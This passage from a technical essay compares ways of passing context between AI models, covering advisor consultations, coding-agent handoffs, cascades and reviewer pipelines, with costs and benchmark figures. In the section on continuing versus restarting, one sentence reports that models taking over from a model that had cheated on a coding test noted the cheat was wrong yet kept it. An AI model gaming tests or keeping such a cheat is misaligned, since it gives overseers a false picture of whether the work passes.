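If a transcript exceeds the advisor's context window (the most text the model can read at once), the server returns an error rather than shortening the transcript, and the executor continues without advice. This should be rare with recent models, since Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a window of a million tokens for Claude 4.6 and later. But a second opinion could be especially useful on tasks long enough to hit the limit.

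### Anthropic's results

Anthropic used Opus 4.6 as the advisor for all its launch figures. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 programming problems in nine languages, Sonnet 4.6 solved about eight more problems with the advisor than alone, a gain of 2.7 percentage points, and cost 11.9% less per task. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with the advisor.

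Adding an expensive model made Sonnet cheaper. Anthropic says this is because a better plan leads to fewer tool calls and a shorter conversation. Lehrburger (2026), in *Cost Optimization on the Claude API*, similarly recommends measuring cost per task rather than per token, because an expensive model can cost less per task if it finishes in fewer turns.

However, the footnotes to the launch post show that the two Sonnet runs differed in more than the advisor. Sonnet alone used adaptive thinking, in which the model reasons before it answers. Sonnet with the advisor had thinking turned off and followed special instructions for coding. Thinking tokens cost money, so some or conceivably all of the 11.9% saving may have come from turning thinking off. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, gives a fairer comparison because thinking was off in every run and no run used the special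 instructions. Anthropic reports that Sonnet also scored higher and cost less per task with the advisor on that benchmark.

The Haiku result is much larger, and it is cleaner because neither Haiku run used thinking or the special instructions. A gap of 21.5 points over 1,266 problems is far too big to be chance. The advisor made Haiku more expensive, but the pair scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone and still cost 85% less per task.

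Newer figures cover Sonnet 5 with Claude Fable 5, a more expensive model than Opus, as its advisor. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming test, the pair reached about 92% of Fable 5's own score at 63% of its cost, with roughly one consultation per task. The podcast SuperDataScience reports that Sonnet 5 alone solved just over 75% of 482 tasks. Since Fable 5 can't score above 100%, the pair can't have scored above about 92%, so the advisor added less than 17 points, and perhaps far less. Anthropic notes that the benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's.

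Anthropic made all of these measurements on its own product, and none compares sending the full transcript with sending a shorter message to the same advisor. They are decent evidence that consulting the advisor helps, but they don't show whether it needs the full transcript.

### When to ask

The transcript grows as the work goes on, so later calls give the advisor more to read. A call at the start sends little more than the task.

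Executors tend to consult the advisor too rarely on coding tasks, so Anthropic tried a reminder. If a Haiku executor hadn't done so in its first turn, the program added a short message before its second turn telling it to consult the advisor if the task involved a non-obvious design decision or a possible failure it hadn't ruled out. Haiku's pass rate rose by about 7 percentage points. The reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly lowered Opus's pass rate.

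The executor called the advisor immediately in 98% of Haiku attempts and 74% of Sonnet attempts that received the reminder. On workloads where the first call normally came at turn 7 or later, a reminder at turn 2 was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. Anthropic attributes the drop to the executor asking before it had read the problem or gathered much context, and says the early call could replace a better one later. The evidence is correlational, so these workloads may have differed in other ways, but the explanation fits the design, because sending the whole transcript is of little use when the executor has barely started. Anthropic therefore recommends finding out when the first call normally happens and setting the reminder for a later turn.

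Stricter rules had mixed results too. One required Haiku to consult the advisor before its first change to any file, even a one-line edit. Instructions built around this rule raised Haiku's pass rate on an internal coding benchmark by about 7.5 points, but lowered its accuracy on a web-browsing benchmark by about 4. A similar rule for Opus gained 7 to 10 points on tasks where it had been consulting too little, but made almost no difference across a mixed workload, because Opus also began consulting on tasks that needed no planning.

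For coding, Anthropic recommends that the executor call the advisor once after reading a few files but before committing to an approach. On difficult tasks, it recommends a second call after the executor has written the code and run the tests. The executor should save its work before the second call in case the session ends before the advisor responds.

*Ask Your Advisor* independently tests when to ask for advice, though with Google's models instead of Anthropic's tool. Gemini 3 Flash was the executor, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it advice at most four times per task. Language models are poor at locating their own mistakes, so the researchers had a separate controller, ARIA, decide when to ask. ARIA could request advice before a step, when progress stalled, or just before the executor delivered its result.

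ARIA is a small lookup table. It distinguishes 24 situations by combining four stages of the task, three kinds of recent output (none, clean, or containing an error), and whether the advisor has already been consulted. For each situation, it learned from 20 to 50 training tasks per benchmark whether consulting or staying silent led to the better average score, with the score of an attempt defined as

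$$G = Y - \kappa N .$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, $N$ is the number of consultations, and $\kappa$ is the penalty for each one. At the default setting, the total penalty for consulting at every opportunity is a tenth of the reward for solving the task. If a task offers five opportunities, $\kappa$ is about 0.02, so a consultation is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 2 percentage points.

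On 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the results were as follows.

| System | Tasks solved | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 18.0% | 11.48 |
| Advisor model doing all the work | 62.0% | 45.90 |
| Cascade based on FrugalGPT | 31.3% | 22.61 |
| Executor with advice timed by ARIA | 48.0% | 22.09 |

ARIA closed 68% of the gap between the two models. Its extra spending was 31% of the difference in their costs, so spending the same money to give randomly chosen tasks to the stronger model would have closed only 31% of the gap. The cascade, which used the same two models, did slightly worse than assigning tasks at random. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, ARIA closed 44% of the gap at 41% of the stronger model's cost. On a customer-service test for a telecoms company, it closed 81% of the gap at 35% of the stronger model's cost.

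ARIA also had a better trade-off between success and cost than following a fixed schedule derived from Anthropic's recommendations or letting the model that directs the workflow decide when to get advice. It beat advice given about as often but at random moments, too. This is the most informative comparison, because it shows that ARIA's gain didn't come merely from the amount of advice. The test sets had only 40 or 50 tasks, each run three times, so I'd put less weight on the exact margins.

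### What a consultation costs

Anthropic charges for the transcript the advisor reads and for the output it writes. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 4 dollars per million input tokens and 20 dollars per million output tokens. An advisor typically produces 1,400 to 1,800 tokens, including thinking. At 1,600 tokens, the output costs 3.2 cents. Reading a 60,000-token transcript costs another 24 cents, for a total of 27.2 cents per consultation.

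Anthropic's documentation describes output as the advisor's largest cost, but at these prices that holds only for transcripts shorter than 8,000 tokens. The threshold is higher for harder problems because the advisor writes more. On a difficult reasoning benchmark, advisors without an output limit produced between 4,200 and 5,900 tokens per call. A limit of 2,048 tokens cut this about sevenfold. Anthropic detected no loss of quality, though with only 40 runs per setting it could have missed a small one.

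The executor's own costs can also rise, because it rereads the advice at each later step and does the extra work the advice calls for. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), which used a specially trained advisor, reports that on the FrontierFinance leaderboard the advised agent cost 23% more per query than the same agent without advice. It still cost 37% less than the agent's high-effort setting and scored higher.

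Each consultation processes the whole transcript again, and the transcript keeps growing, so the total cost rises faster than the number of consultations. Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider stores the processed start of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, which suits a transcript that grows only at the end. For Opus 5.5, storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reusing it costs 0.05 times the normal price.

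Suppose the executor consults three times, once after looking around, once when it gets stuck, and once before it finishes.

| Consultation | Transcript in tokens | Reading without caching, in cents | Reading with caching, in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Second | 60,000 | 24.0 | 25.2 |
| Third | 80,000 | 32.0 | 11.2 |
| Total | | 60.0 | 41.4 |

The output adds 9.6 cents to either total. After two consultations, caching has cost 30.2 cents, compared with 28.0 cents without it, because the second transcript contains 50,000 new tokens, which the server stores at the higher price, and only 10,000 old tokens it can reuse. The third consultation reuses 60,000 tokens, and the saving easily covers the earlier loss.

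In general, let $L_1, \dots, L_n$ be the lengths of the transcript at each consultation. With caching, the server stores every token of the final transcript once and reuses the earlier versions, so caching saves money when

$$0.95\,(L_1 + \dots + L_{n-1}) > 0.25\,L_n .$$

With two consultations, caching breaks even only if the first transcript is at least 26% as long as the second. The first transcript is often shorter than that when the first call comes early and the second comes late, which is consistent with Anthropic's rule of thumb that caching breaks even at roughly three calls. Anthropic's pricing page says that caching pays off after a single reuse, which is true when the prompt hasn't changed between calls.

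The stored copy also expires after five minutes unless another request uses it, and a coding agent may easily work for longer than that between consultations. If it expired before both of the later calls, the server would store the whole transcript three times, and the reading would cost 75 cents. Anthropic offers a one-hour version, but storing text then costs twice the normal price, so the three consultations would cost 65.4 cents, still more than without caching.

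According to Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, the advisor in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, processes the full transcript anew on each call, and Claude Code has no setting to limit the number of calls. In *AdviSD* (2026), the advisor instead keeps its own running conversation and receives only the messages added since its last turn. The model provider still has to process or cache the old messages, because they remain in that conversation.

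The relative cost of a consultation also depends on the executor. Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5, and Haiku 5.5 costs a fortieth as much on prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. The 27.2 cents for one consultation over 60,000 tokens would pay for Haiku 5.5 to read 2.7 million tokens, so with Haiku 5.5 as the executor, the advisor could easily account for most of the bill.

### Handoffs that a developer can filter

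In the Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the sending model starts a takeover by calling a tool with a name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent". The developer can filter the conversation before the receiver sees it.

Filtering can save a lot of money. If 60,000 of a transcript's 80,000 tokens are tool results, removing them cuts the cost of reading it from 32 cents to 8, assuming the receiver charges the same as Opus 5.5. The filter would remove the shop's payment lookup, but it would do so in every double-charge case, so a developer could find the mistake by testing one. A model that writes its own summaries, however, might mention the earlier refund for one customer and omit it for the next.

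The developer's code can also start fetching data as soon as the handoff begins. The shop could use this to pull the payment log for every refund case, even if the first agent never opened it. Anthropic's advisor sees the log only if the executor has opened it.

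## Coding agents that take over interrupted work

Unlike an executor that consults an advisor, a model that takes over a programming task has no record of its own. It inherits the files the sender edited, so it has some of the evidence whatever the handoff message contains. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measures how much the rest of the evidence helps. The paper defines handoff debt as the extra work a receiver does because the handoff left too much out, such as rereading files, rerunning tests and working out why the sender changed a line.

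### Four messages about the same files

KC and Budathoki took 75 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, each rated as taking between 15 minutes and four hours to fix. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, began each repair. The researchers interrupted it at three points, which were its first edit to the source code, the first test result after an edit, and the first edit after a failed test. 31 of the 75 repairs reached the last point, which gave 181 stopping points in all.

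At each stopping point, a receiver got the original bug report, the files as the sender had left them, and one of four handoff messages:

- nothing more
- the full record of the sender's commands, edits and results
- free-form notes that the sender's model wrote from the record
- a structured form

The receivers were Gemma 4 31B, Devstral Small 2 24B and another copy of Qwen. With 181 stopping points, four messages and three receivers, the experiment took 2,172 runs.

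The form had 14 fields.

| Fields that a program filled in | Fields that the sender's model wrote |
|---|---|
| Whether the repository had changed | Understanding of the problem |
| Changed source files | Work completed |
| Other files left behind | Evidence observed |
| Test result after the latest source change | Failures and error messages |
| Latest test command | Remaining uncertainty |
| Latest test output | What might need undoing |
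| State of the work | Recommended next action |

The "state of the work" field is a possible flaw because it could read "unresolved; needs completion", and KC and Budathoki use nearly the same words to label whether the files already passed the official tests. They don't make clear whether the form's label came from those tests. If it did, the form included information no real sender would have. Any advantage this gave was probably small, since the form did no better than the free notes overall.

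Every receiver also got the same instructions to treat the handoff message as history rather than fact, check important claims, and avoid starting over unless the existing changes were clearly wrong.

### Why a longer message can cost less

These are the results when one copy of Qwen took over from another.

| Handoff message | Median events | Median prompt tokens | Repairs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
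| Files only | 99 | 1,630,000 | 46.4% |
| Full record | 41 | 811,000 | 52.5% |
| Free notes | 53 | 602,000 | 51.4% |
| Structured form | 55 | 660,000 | 50.8% |

An event is either an action by the model or the result of that action, so 99 events are about 50 actions. Prompt tokens count everything the receiver read during the takeover, including text it read more than once. Across the three receivers, the full record cut the median number of events by 57–59%, while the notes and the form cut it by 20–46%. Prompt tokens fell by 42–63%.

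The full record saved tokens even though it made the first prompt much longer. The median first prompt had 87,000 characters with the record, about 10,000 with either kind of notes, and 7,200 with the files only. But a model rereads the whole conversation at every call. If the first prompt has $P$ tokens and each call adds $a$ more, then $n$ calls read a total of

$$nP + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens. The second term grows with roughly the square of the number of calls, so avoiding calls late in a long run saves the most.

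A rough calculation with Qwen's numbers shows the effect. At four characters per token, the first prompt is about 2,000 tokens with only the files and 22,000 with the record. If each call adds 1,250 tokens, the receiver reads 1.63 million tokens over 50 calls with only the files, and 0.68 million over 20 calls with the record. The record's extra 20,000 tokens add 400,000 tokens over those 20 calls, but the 30 calls that the receiver no longer makes would have read 1.35 million. With the notes, 26 calls starting from 2,500 tokens read 0.47 million. The real totals for the record and the notes were higher than these estimates. The notes still used fewer tokens than the record, even though they led to more events, because the receiver had less to reread.

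The saving in money would be smaller, since cached text is cheap to reread. At the caching prices for Claude Opus 5.5, the input cost in this calculation falls by 44%, compared with 58% for the tokens. KC and Budathoki also left out the tokens used to write the notes, but this hardly matters, because writing them takes about 20,000 tokens, roughly one reading of the record, and the notes save Qwen about a million.

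The paper's confidence intervals describe the change within matched pairs of runs, in which the same receiver started from the same files with and without a message. They don't apply to these changes in medians. For Qwen with the full record, the median fell by 59%, but the interval for the matched change runs from 42% to 50%. Both figures can be right. Suppose three takeovers need 20, 100 and 200 events with the files only, and 20, 40 and 180 with the record. The median falls by 60%, from 100 to 40, but the average change per pair is only 23%. The matched figures are the better guide to what one takeover will save, and some are small, such as Gemma's with the form, where the interval runs from 1% to 18%. The intervals may be too narrow, because they treat the 181 stopping points as independent even though they come from only 75 tasks.

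KC and Budathoki found the same overall pattern in two further checks. They ran 40 of the Qwen takeovers three times each, and median events fell by 43–59%. They then tested all nine pairings of the three models as sender and receiver, in 6,120 runs, and the full record reduced median events in every pairing.

### Finishing a repair and leaving one alone

The full record raised the share of solved repairs by 6.1 percentage points for Qwen, 6.6 for Gemma and 14.9 for Devstral. For Devstral, the notes raised it by 9.4 points and the form by 10.5. For Qwen and Gemma, the gains from the notes and the form were between 1.1 and 5.0 points, small enough to be due to chance.

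These figures count both the repairs the receiver finished and the working repairs it left intact. At 61 of the 181 stopping points, the sender had already fixed the bug, and the receiver only had to avoid breaking the fix. With the files only, Qwen solved 84 cases, but 54 of them were already solved when it took over. Of the 110 repairs that were simply unfinished, it completed 26 with the files only, 30 with the record, 31 with the notes and 29 with the form. So context made Qwen much faster but not much better at finishing repairs. Devstral broke 14 of the 61 working repairs with the files only and 3 with the record, which accounts for 11 of the 27 extra cases it solved with the record.

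The files alone were least adequate after a failed test. Qwen then solved 35.5% of cases with only the files, and the record added 12.9 points, compared with just 1.3 points after a first edit. Devstral's rate after a failed test rose from 19.4% to 38.7% with the record. By that stage the files contain the sender's latest guess, but they don't show which test failed, what the error message was, or which earlier fix the sender had given up on, so a receiver may well try that fix again.

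Receivers with only the files also needed the most events after a failed test, with medians of 122 for Qwen and 191 for Devstral. Task difficulty probably explains part of this, since an easy repair may never fail a test. It can't explain the gain from the record, because that comparison uses the same files. But with only 31 stopping points, a difference of 12.9 percentage points is four repairs, and Gemma completed two fewer repairs with the free notes than with only the files.

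No single format worked best in every individual case either. Qwen completed one repair to the documentation tool Sphinx only when it had the full record. It completed another only with the form, which identified the bug, the relevant test and the sender's doubts about its partial fix. On a repair to pytest, a testing tool, Qwen succeeded with the record or the free notes but failed with the form, which didn't make clear whether the tests had passed.

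All of these results come from one agent environment and three open models with 24 to 31 billion parameters. The experimenters also chose when to interrupt the sender. An agent that defers because it is stuck is likely to leave worse work behind than one stopped after its first edit, and its record may be less useful.

### Records of failure

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) reports the opposite order for records of that kind. Letta, a company that builds agents, gave other models terminal tasks that GPT-4o mini had attempted and failed. These models did best with only the files, worse with a summary added, and worst with the full action history. All of these histories ended in failure, whereas a third of KC and Budathoki's stopping points already contained a working repair. That difference seems the most likely explanation, although the models and tasks also differed.

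*ContinuityBench*, a 2026 benchmark, interrupts agents during customer-service, app and terminal tasks. With GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, interruptions cut the average success rate from 41.7% to 28.0%. A structured summary alone beat the same summary with the full history in 11 of 18 settings. A result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that the history hurts. It does suggest that adding the full history to a decent summary doesn't reliably help the receiver.

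A designer who has to shorten the record could also keep only its most recent part. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) compared this with a structured summary of the same length. All six receiving models were better at locating relevant code with the summary. In 217 of the 300 code tasks, the full history mentioned a relevant file but its most recent part did not. On a second set of tasks, which tested whether receivers respected earlier decisions and completed actions, five of the six models had a higher average score with the summary. All six scored higher still with the full history, though these were synthetic tasks in which no receiver edited any files.

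### Continue or start again

A receiver about as capable as the sender can benefit from the sender's record, but the coding agents that Ganz and colleagues studied did worse with a weaker model's record and files than with the files alone. The same experiment tested whether the stronger model should continue the weaker model's work at all. In the restart condition, the stronger model discarded everything and began from the original bug report. The costs below include the weaker model's work, even when the stronger model discarded it.

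| What the stronger model did | Claude: solved | Claude: cost per task | GPT: solved | GPT: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued with the full record | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Continued with the weaker model's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Continued with the files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Started again | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

The Claude pair was Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and the GPT pair was GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. Starting again solved the most tasks in both pairs, and with Claude it was also cheaper than continuing from the full record. The cheapest way to continue was from the summary. Starting again cost more than that, by about $2.03 for each additional repair with Claude and $1.61 with GPT, but most bugs worth fixing justify the extra expense.

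The record did help when a weaker model took over from a stronger one. Removing it lowered the weaker model's success rate from 65.6% to 60.9% in the Claude pair and from 81.0% to 75.4% in the GPT pair. This fits KC and Budathoki's results, where Devstral solved the fewest repairs with only the files and gained the most from Qwen's record. A record seems to help when its reasoning is at least as good as the receiver's own, though neither experiment tested that directly.

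The GPT results also show that fewer steps don't always mean greater efficiency. Sol averaged 17 steps when it took over with Luna's full record, compared with 25 when it had only the files, but its solve rate was 12 points lower. It may have stopped early because it had accepted Luna's diagnosis. KC and Budathoki's efficiency gains look more genuine, since solve rates rose as the number of events fell.

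Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of acceptance in *SWE-Residual*, where the receiver had only the files. They collected repairs that a first agent had submitted as complete but that failed hidden tests, then gave five other agents the original request and the faulty files. On the programming tasks, success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when the same agents started from clean files. The median set of faulty files passed 98.4% of the tests, which probably made the work easier to accept. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash inspected the changes, ran the visible tests and submitted the work without editing a file because the tests passed. The submission failed 11 hidden tests, all of which Gemini had passed when it started from clean files.

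Any of the agents could have discarded the inherited changes, and none did. It is therefore better for the system's designer to decide whether to start again than to leave that choice to the receiving agent. These agents had no warning that the earlier attempt had failed. A deferral would normally include one, but it may not be enough. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that many models that took over from one that had cheated on a coding test pointed out that the cheat was wrong and then kept it.

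Starting again wastes little if the weaker model stops early. In *SWE-Router*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026) let a cheap model work for three turns, and a trained scorer then predicts from that work whether it will succeed. If success looks unlikely, a stronger model starts from the original bug report, without the partial work. This gave a better trade-off between cost and successful repairs than judging from the bug report alone. Son and colleagues say they withhold the cheap model's reasoning because it can bias the stronger one towards the same mistakes, but they didn't test that choice.

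*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to restart a failing run without losing its useful edits. When a small monitoring model predicts failure, a new run starts from the original files without the old run's record. The new run receives the earlier edits as a patch, which it can inspect, apply or discard. With Qwen3.6-27B, this raised the solve rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, compared with 66.8% for a restart without the patch. The gain was about five repairs on a test set of 100, and the monitor's setting allowed it to stop up to a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. The same model made both attempts, so it is unclear whether a stronger model would benefit from a weaker one's patch.

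### Actions that can't be undone

A program can restore a code repository to its original state, but it can't take back a payment. If a stronger model restarted the double-charge case after the shop's assistant had issued a refund, it might issue a second one. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent has paid an invoice but hasn't yet sent the receipt.

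Their system writes a contract from the record and the confirmations that the tools returned. It lists what is already fixed, such as the payment, and what remains to be done, such as sending the receipt. The stronger model then proposes a plan for all the remaining work, and a program checks the whole plan against the contract before allowing any action that changes something. A plan that repeats the payment or omits the receipt fails the check. The system writes the contract before it receives the plan because a checker that examines only the proposed actions can't detect a missing one. The system counts the task as complete only when the tools confirm each result.

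In five test environments, GPT-5.4-mini started the tasks and GPT-5.5 finished them under this system. The pair succeeded on 70.8% of tasks at 34.6% of the cost of GPT-5.5 working alone, which succeeded on 69.6%. The contract is the system's weak point. In an independent audit, the system recovered 62 of 68 required changes. If the shop's contract listed the refund but left out the bank's Friday deadline, a plan that missed the deadline would still pass the check.

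## Reviewer models that receive the first model's answer

A coding agent that takes over files edited by another model always sees that model's answer, because the edits are the answer. When the task is to answer a question, the designer can give the large model the question alone or add the small model's answer, with or without its reasoning.

Sending the first model's answer can save work, since correcting a draft is often quicker than starting again. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes translation systems in which a more capable model edits a first draft instead of translating the text again. An answer can also show which point is uncertain. If the shop's assistant writes "refund her, unless the first refund is still on its way", the reviewer can start by checking the status of the first refund. The main objection is that a wrong answer may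 anchor the reviewer. Review can also make a correct answer wrong, if a mistaken objection leads a model to change it.

### What a stronger receiver has to gain

The sender's answer can raise accuracy only on questions that the sender gets right and the receiver would get wrong alone, and can lower it only where the reverse is true. In the earlier example of a cascade that defers 300 questions, the small model would be right on 156 of them and the large model, working alone, on 234. Suppose both would be right on 148. The small model's answers can then correct the large model on at most 8 questions, but could mislead it on the 86 that only the large model would get right. Sending those answers raises accuracy only if they mislead the large model on fewer than 8 of the 86, or about 9%.

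Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured such losses in *Contextual Drag*. They gave models competition mathematics problems, either alone or with a wrong solution written by an open model and an instruction to check it before solving the problem. The open models sometimes solved these problems and sometimes didn't, which makes the problems much like the borderline cases a cascade would defer. The results are averages over four competitions, with 60 problems in all.

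| Receiver | Question alone | With one wrong solution | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 65% |

At GPT-5's rate, the large model in the example would lose about 3 of the 86 right answers, so sending the small model's answers could produce a net gain of up to 5 right answers. At GPT-OSS-120B's rate, it would lose about 20, so sending them would be a mistake. GPT-5's losses varied, from about 6 points on two of the competitions to almost nothing on the other two. Two Gemini models also lost little, but their unaided scores are identical on three of the four competitions, which may be a copying error.

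Open models did substantially worse on most tests when Cheng and colleagues gave them a solution and told them it was wrong than when the models got the question alone. In the Game of 24, a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers, the models' new attempts also resembled the wrong solution more closely than attempts made from scratch did. GPT-OSS-20B was still much less accurate than with the question alone even when it had correctly marked the solution as incorrect.

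One partial remedy was to have the receiver plan its own approach first, then keep only the useful steps of the solution it received. On one competition, this raised a 32-billion-parameter Nemotron model from 65% to 92%, above its unaided 80%. It raised GPT-OSS-20B from 21% to 46%, still below its unaided 59%. The method also at least doubled the cost of running the receiver.

### The answer with or without its reasoning

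The most useful experiment for a cascade designer would compare a strong model's results when it receives only the question, the question and a weak model's answer, or the question, answer, and reasoning. No sound experiment seems to have done this. Cheng and colleagues used strong models as receivers but didn't test the answer without its reasoning.

*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) compared all three messages, but it used the same 4-billion-parameter model as sender and receiver, and the receiver got four attempted solutions at once. When all four were wrong, accuracy was 15.5% with the solutions and 27.7% with the question alone. When at least two were right, accuracy was 88.7% with the solutions and 59.7% without them. When exactly one was right, average accuracy was higher with the solutions, but the result was inconclusive.

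Showing the model the solutions' reasoning as well as their answers did little to improve its accuracy. When at least two solutions were right, adding the reasoning raised accuracy by 16.1 points if a program scored the first answer in each response, but by only 0.8 points if it scored the final answer. The smaller figure matters more because a user would act on the final answer. Reasoning helped, however, in an artificial task where the right answer was the sum of two numbers from two wrong solutions. The model scored 76.7% with the full solutions and zero with only the question or only the answers.

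Farmanfarmaian's results also show how much work an earlier attempt can save. When all four solutions were wrong, the model wrote an average of 1,737 tokens after reading them, compared with 8,310 when it started afresh. But it read 18,722 tokens instead of 218. If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, as with Claude Opus 5.5, the total cost is 34% lower. Accuracy also fell, so the model probably saved some of those tokens by skipping work it needed to do.

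Reasoning can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026), Qwen3.5-27B answered 300 multiple-choice questions that it almost always got right on its own. When a note after the options named a wrong one, the model erred 21.7% of the time. Adding a false argument to the note raised this to 40.4%, and moving both ahead of the question raised it to 67.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 had written the arguments to be as persuasive as possible, so an honest mistake by a weak model would probably do less harm. If the reviewer has to receive the first model's reasoning, it still seems safer to put it after the question. A designer should also avoid presenting the first model as an authority, since that and an assertive tone each raised errors by 10 to 27 points.

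The receiver could also solve the case itself before seeing the sender's answer. When Ni showed Qwen its own correct solution before the misleading note, a bare note lost most of its effect and a note with an argument lost about half. But a receiver also tends to stick with a wrong first attempt. A bare note with the right answer corrected 80% of Qwen's wrong answers when Qwen hadn't seen its earlier attempt, but only 23% when it had. Solving first therefore suits a receiver that is usually right, although it gives up most of the saving in work.

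### One model answers and another reviews

A review-and-revise pipeline is a form of consultation in which the receiver comments on the sender's answer and the sender revises it. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tested such a pipeline on 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved each of 100 problems once and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed all 100 solutions: another instance of the same Gemini model, the mid-tier gpt-oss-20b from a different model family, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. Each reviewer saw the problem and the last 2,000 characters of the solution, but not the correct answer, and either accepted the solution or rejected it with a written critique. After a rejection, Gemini received its solution and the critique and revised the solution once.

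A program compared the answers before and after each revision. It recorded a repair if a wrong answer became right, damage if a right answer became wrong, a miscorrection if one wrong answer replaced another, and no change if Gemini returned the same answer.

| Outcome | Gemini reviewing itself | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections | 59 | 28 | 2 |
| Repairs | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Damage | 3 | 0 | 0 |
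| No change, answer was wrong | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| No change, answer was right | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Miscorrections | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |

Review by gpt-oss-20b raised accuracy by 12 percentage points and made no right answers wrong. Self-review raised it by 6 points, which could be due to chance. Self-review rejected 2.1 times as many answers as gpt-oss-20b, but 15% of its rejections led to a repair, compared with 43% for gpt-oss-20b. The number of repairs differed much less, with 9 from self-review and 12 from gpt-oss-20b. Self-review also rejected 18 of the 52 right answers (35%), while gpt-oss-20b rejected one.

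Gemini's self-review rejected 18 right answers, but Gemini kept 15 of them, which limited the harm. The 3 it changed all became wrong. If it had also changed the other 15 to wrong answers, final accuracy would have been 43%, compared with 52% without any review.

The value of review also depends on how often the sender is right to begin with. Let $a$ be the sender's initial accuracy, $R$ the share of its wrong answers that review repairs, and $D$ the share of its right answers that review damages. The change in accuracy is

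$$(1-a)\,R - a\,D .$$

For self-review, $R$ was 9/48 and $D$ was 3/52. If those rates held for a sender that was right 90% of the time, self-review would lower its accuracy by about 3 percentage points. It would break even for a sender that was right about 76% of the time. This is a reason to send only doubtful answers to review.

Tanveer describes the study as a pilot, and it lacks two useful comparisons. It did not give Gemini a second attempt without a critique, so some of the repairs may have come from trying again. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters did 6.1 points worse when it reflected on its failed program than when it tried again without seeing it. The study also did not test gpt-oss-20b on solving the problems itself. If it could have solved more than 64 of them, sending it only the question would have been simpler and more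 accurate.

The experiment also can't show whether gpt-oss-20b did better because it came from a different model family or because it was a better judge of mathematics. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) points out that using a different model doesn't guarantee different errors. Its framework also includes other kinds of independence, such as keeping the reviewer from seeing the conversation that produced the answer.

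### The capability floor

Llama accepted 98 of the 100 solutions. In one case, it confirmed in fluent mathematical language that the answer was 6 when it was 133. The two solutions it rejected were wrong, but Gemini gave the same answers again, so review changed no answers and raised the average number of tokens per problem from 668 to 1,353. Tanveer uses the term "capability floor" for the level of competence below which a reviewer adds computation but no benefit.

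The study doesn't establish how capable a reviewer must be. With a longer prompt, Llama returned mostly empty text, so its performance depended partly on the instructions. A reviewer weaker than the sender can still be useful because it can request an explanation of how one step follows from another, even if it can't produce the answer itself. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini checked a substantially larger model's answers to chemistry questions, and all the answers in the high-confidence group were right. A Gemini Flash-Lite model was a poor checker in the same study because it raised objections and then accepted any confident-sounding reply.

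### Why most revisions can be wrong while accuracy rises

Tanveer cites a finding that 53–94% of revisions made after a model flags an error are wrong. The original paper, *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026), counts every change of answer as a detection, even if nothing flagged an error. The range covers 14 combinations of model, test and method, in which models either debated with copies of themselves or reviewed their own answers. By the same measure, 74% of changed answers in Tanveer's study were wrong after self-review, compared with 50% after review by gpt-oss-20b.

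A high rate of wrong revisions doesn't necessarily lower accuracy, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged. When copies of GPT-4.1 debated competition problems, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Majority voting may explain part of the rise.

The 53–94% figure doesn't separate these harmless changes from damage. Nilayam and colleagues say that fewer than 2% of the changes started from a right answer, but this is hard to reconcile with their results. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to graduate-level science questions, it changed about 22% of them, and about a third of the new answers were right. Those repairs should have added 7 points to accuracy, but it fell by 2 points, which implies that about 9% of all answers went from right to wrong. Unreadable answers could account for some of these losses, but the researchers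 aimed to keep such answers below 6%. Tanveer's method of counting repairs and damage separately is therefore more useful for deciding whether to add a reviewer.

### Critiques that change nothing

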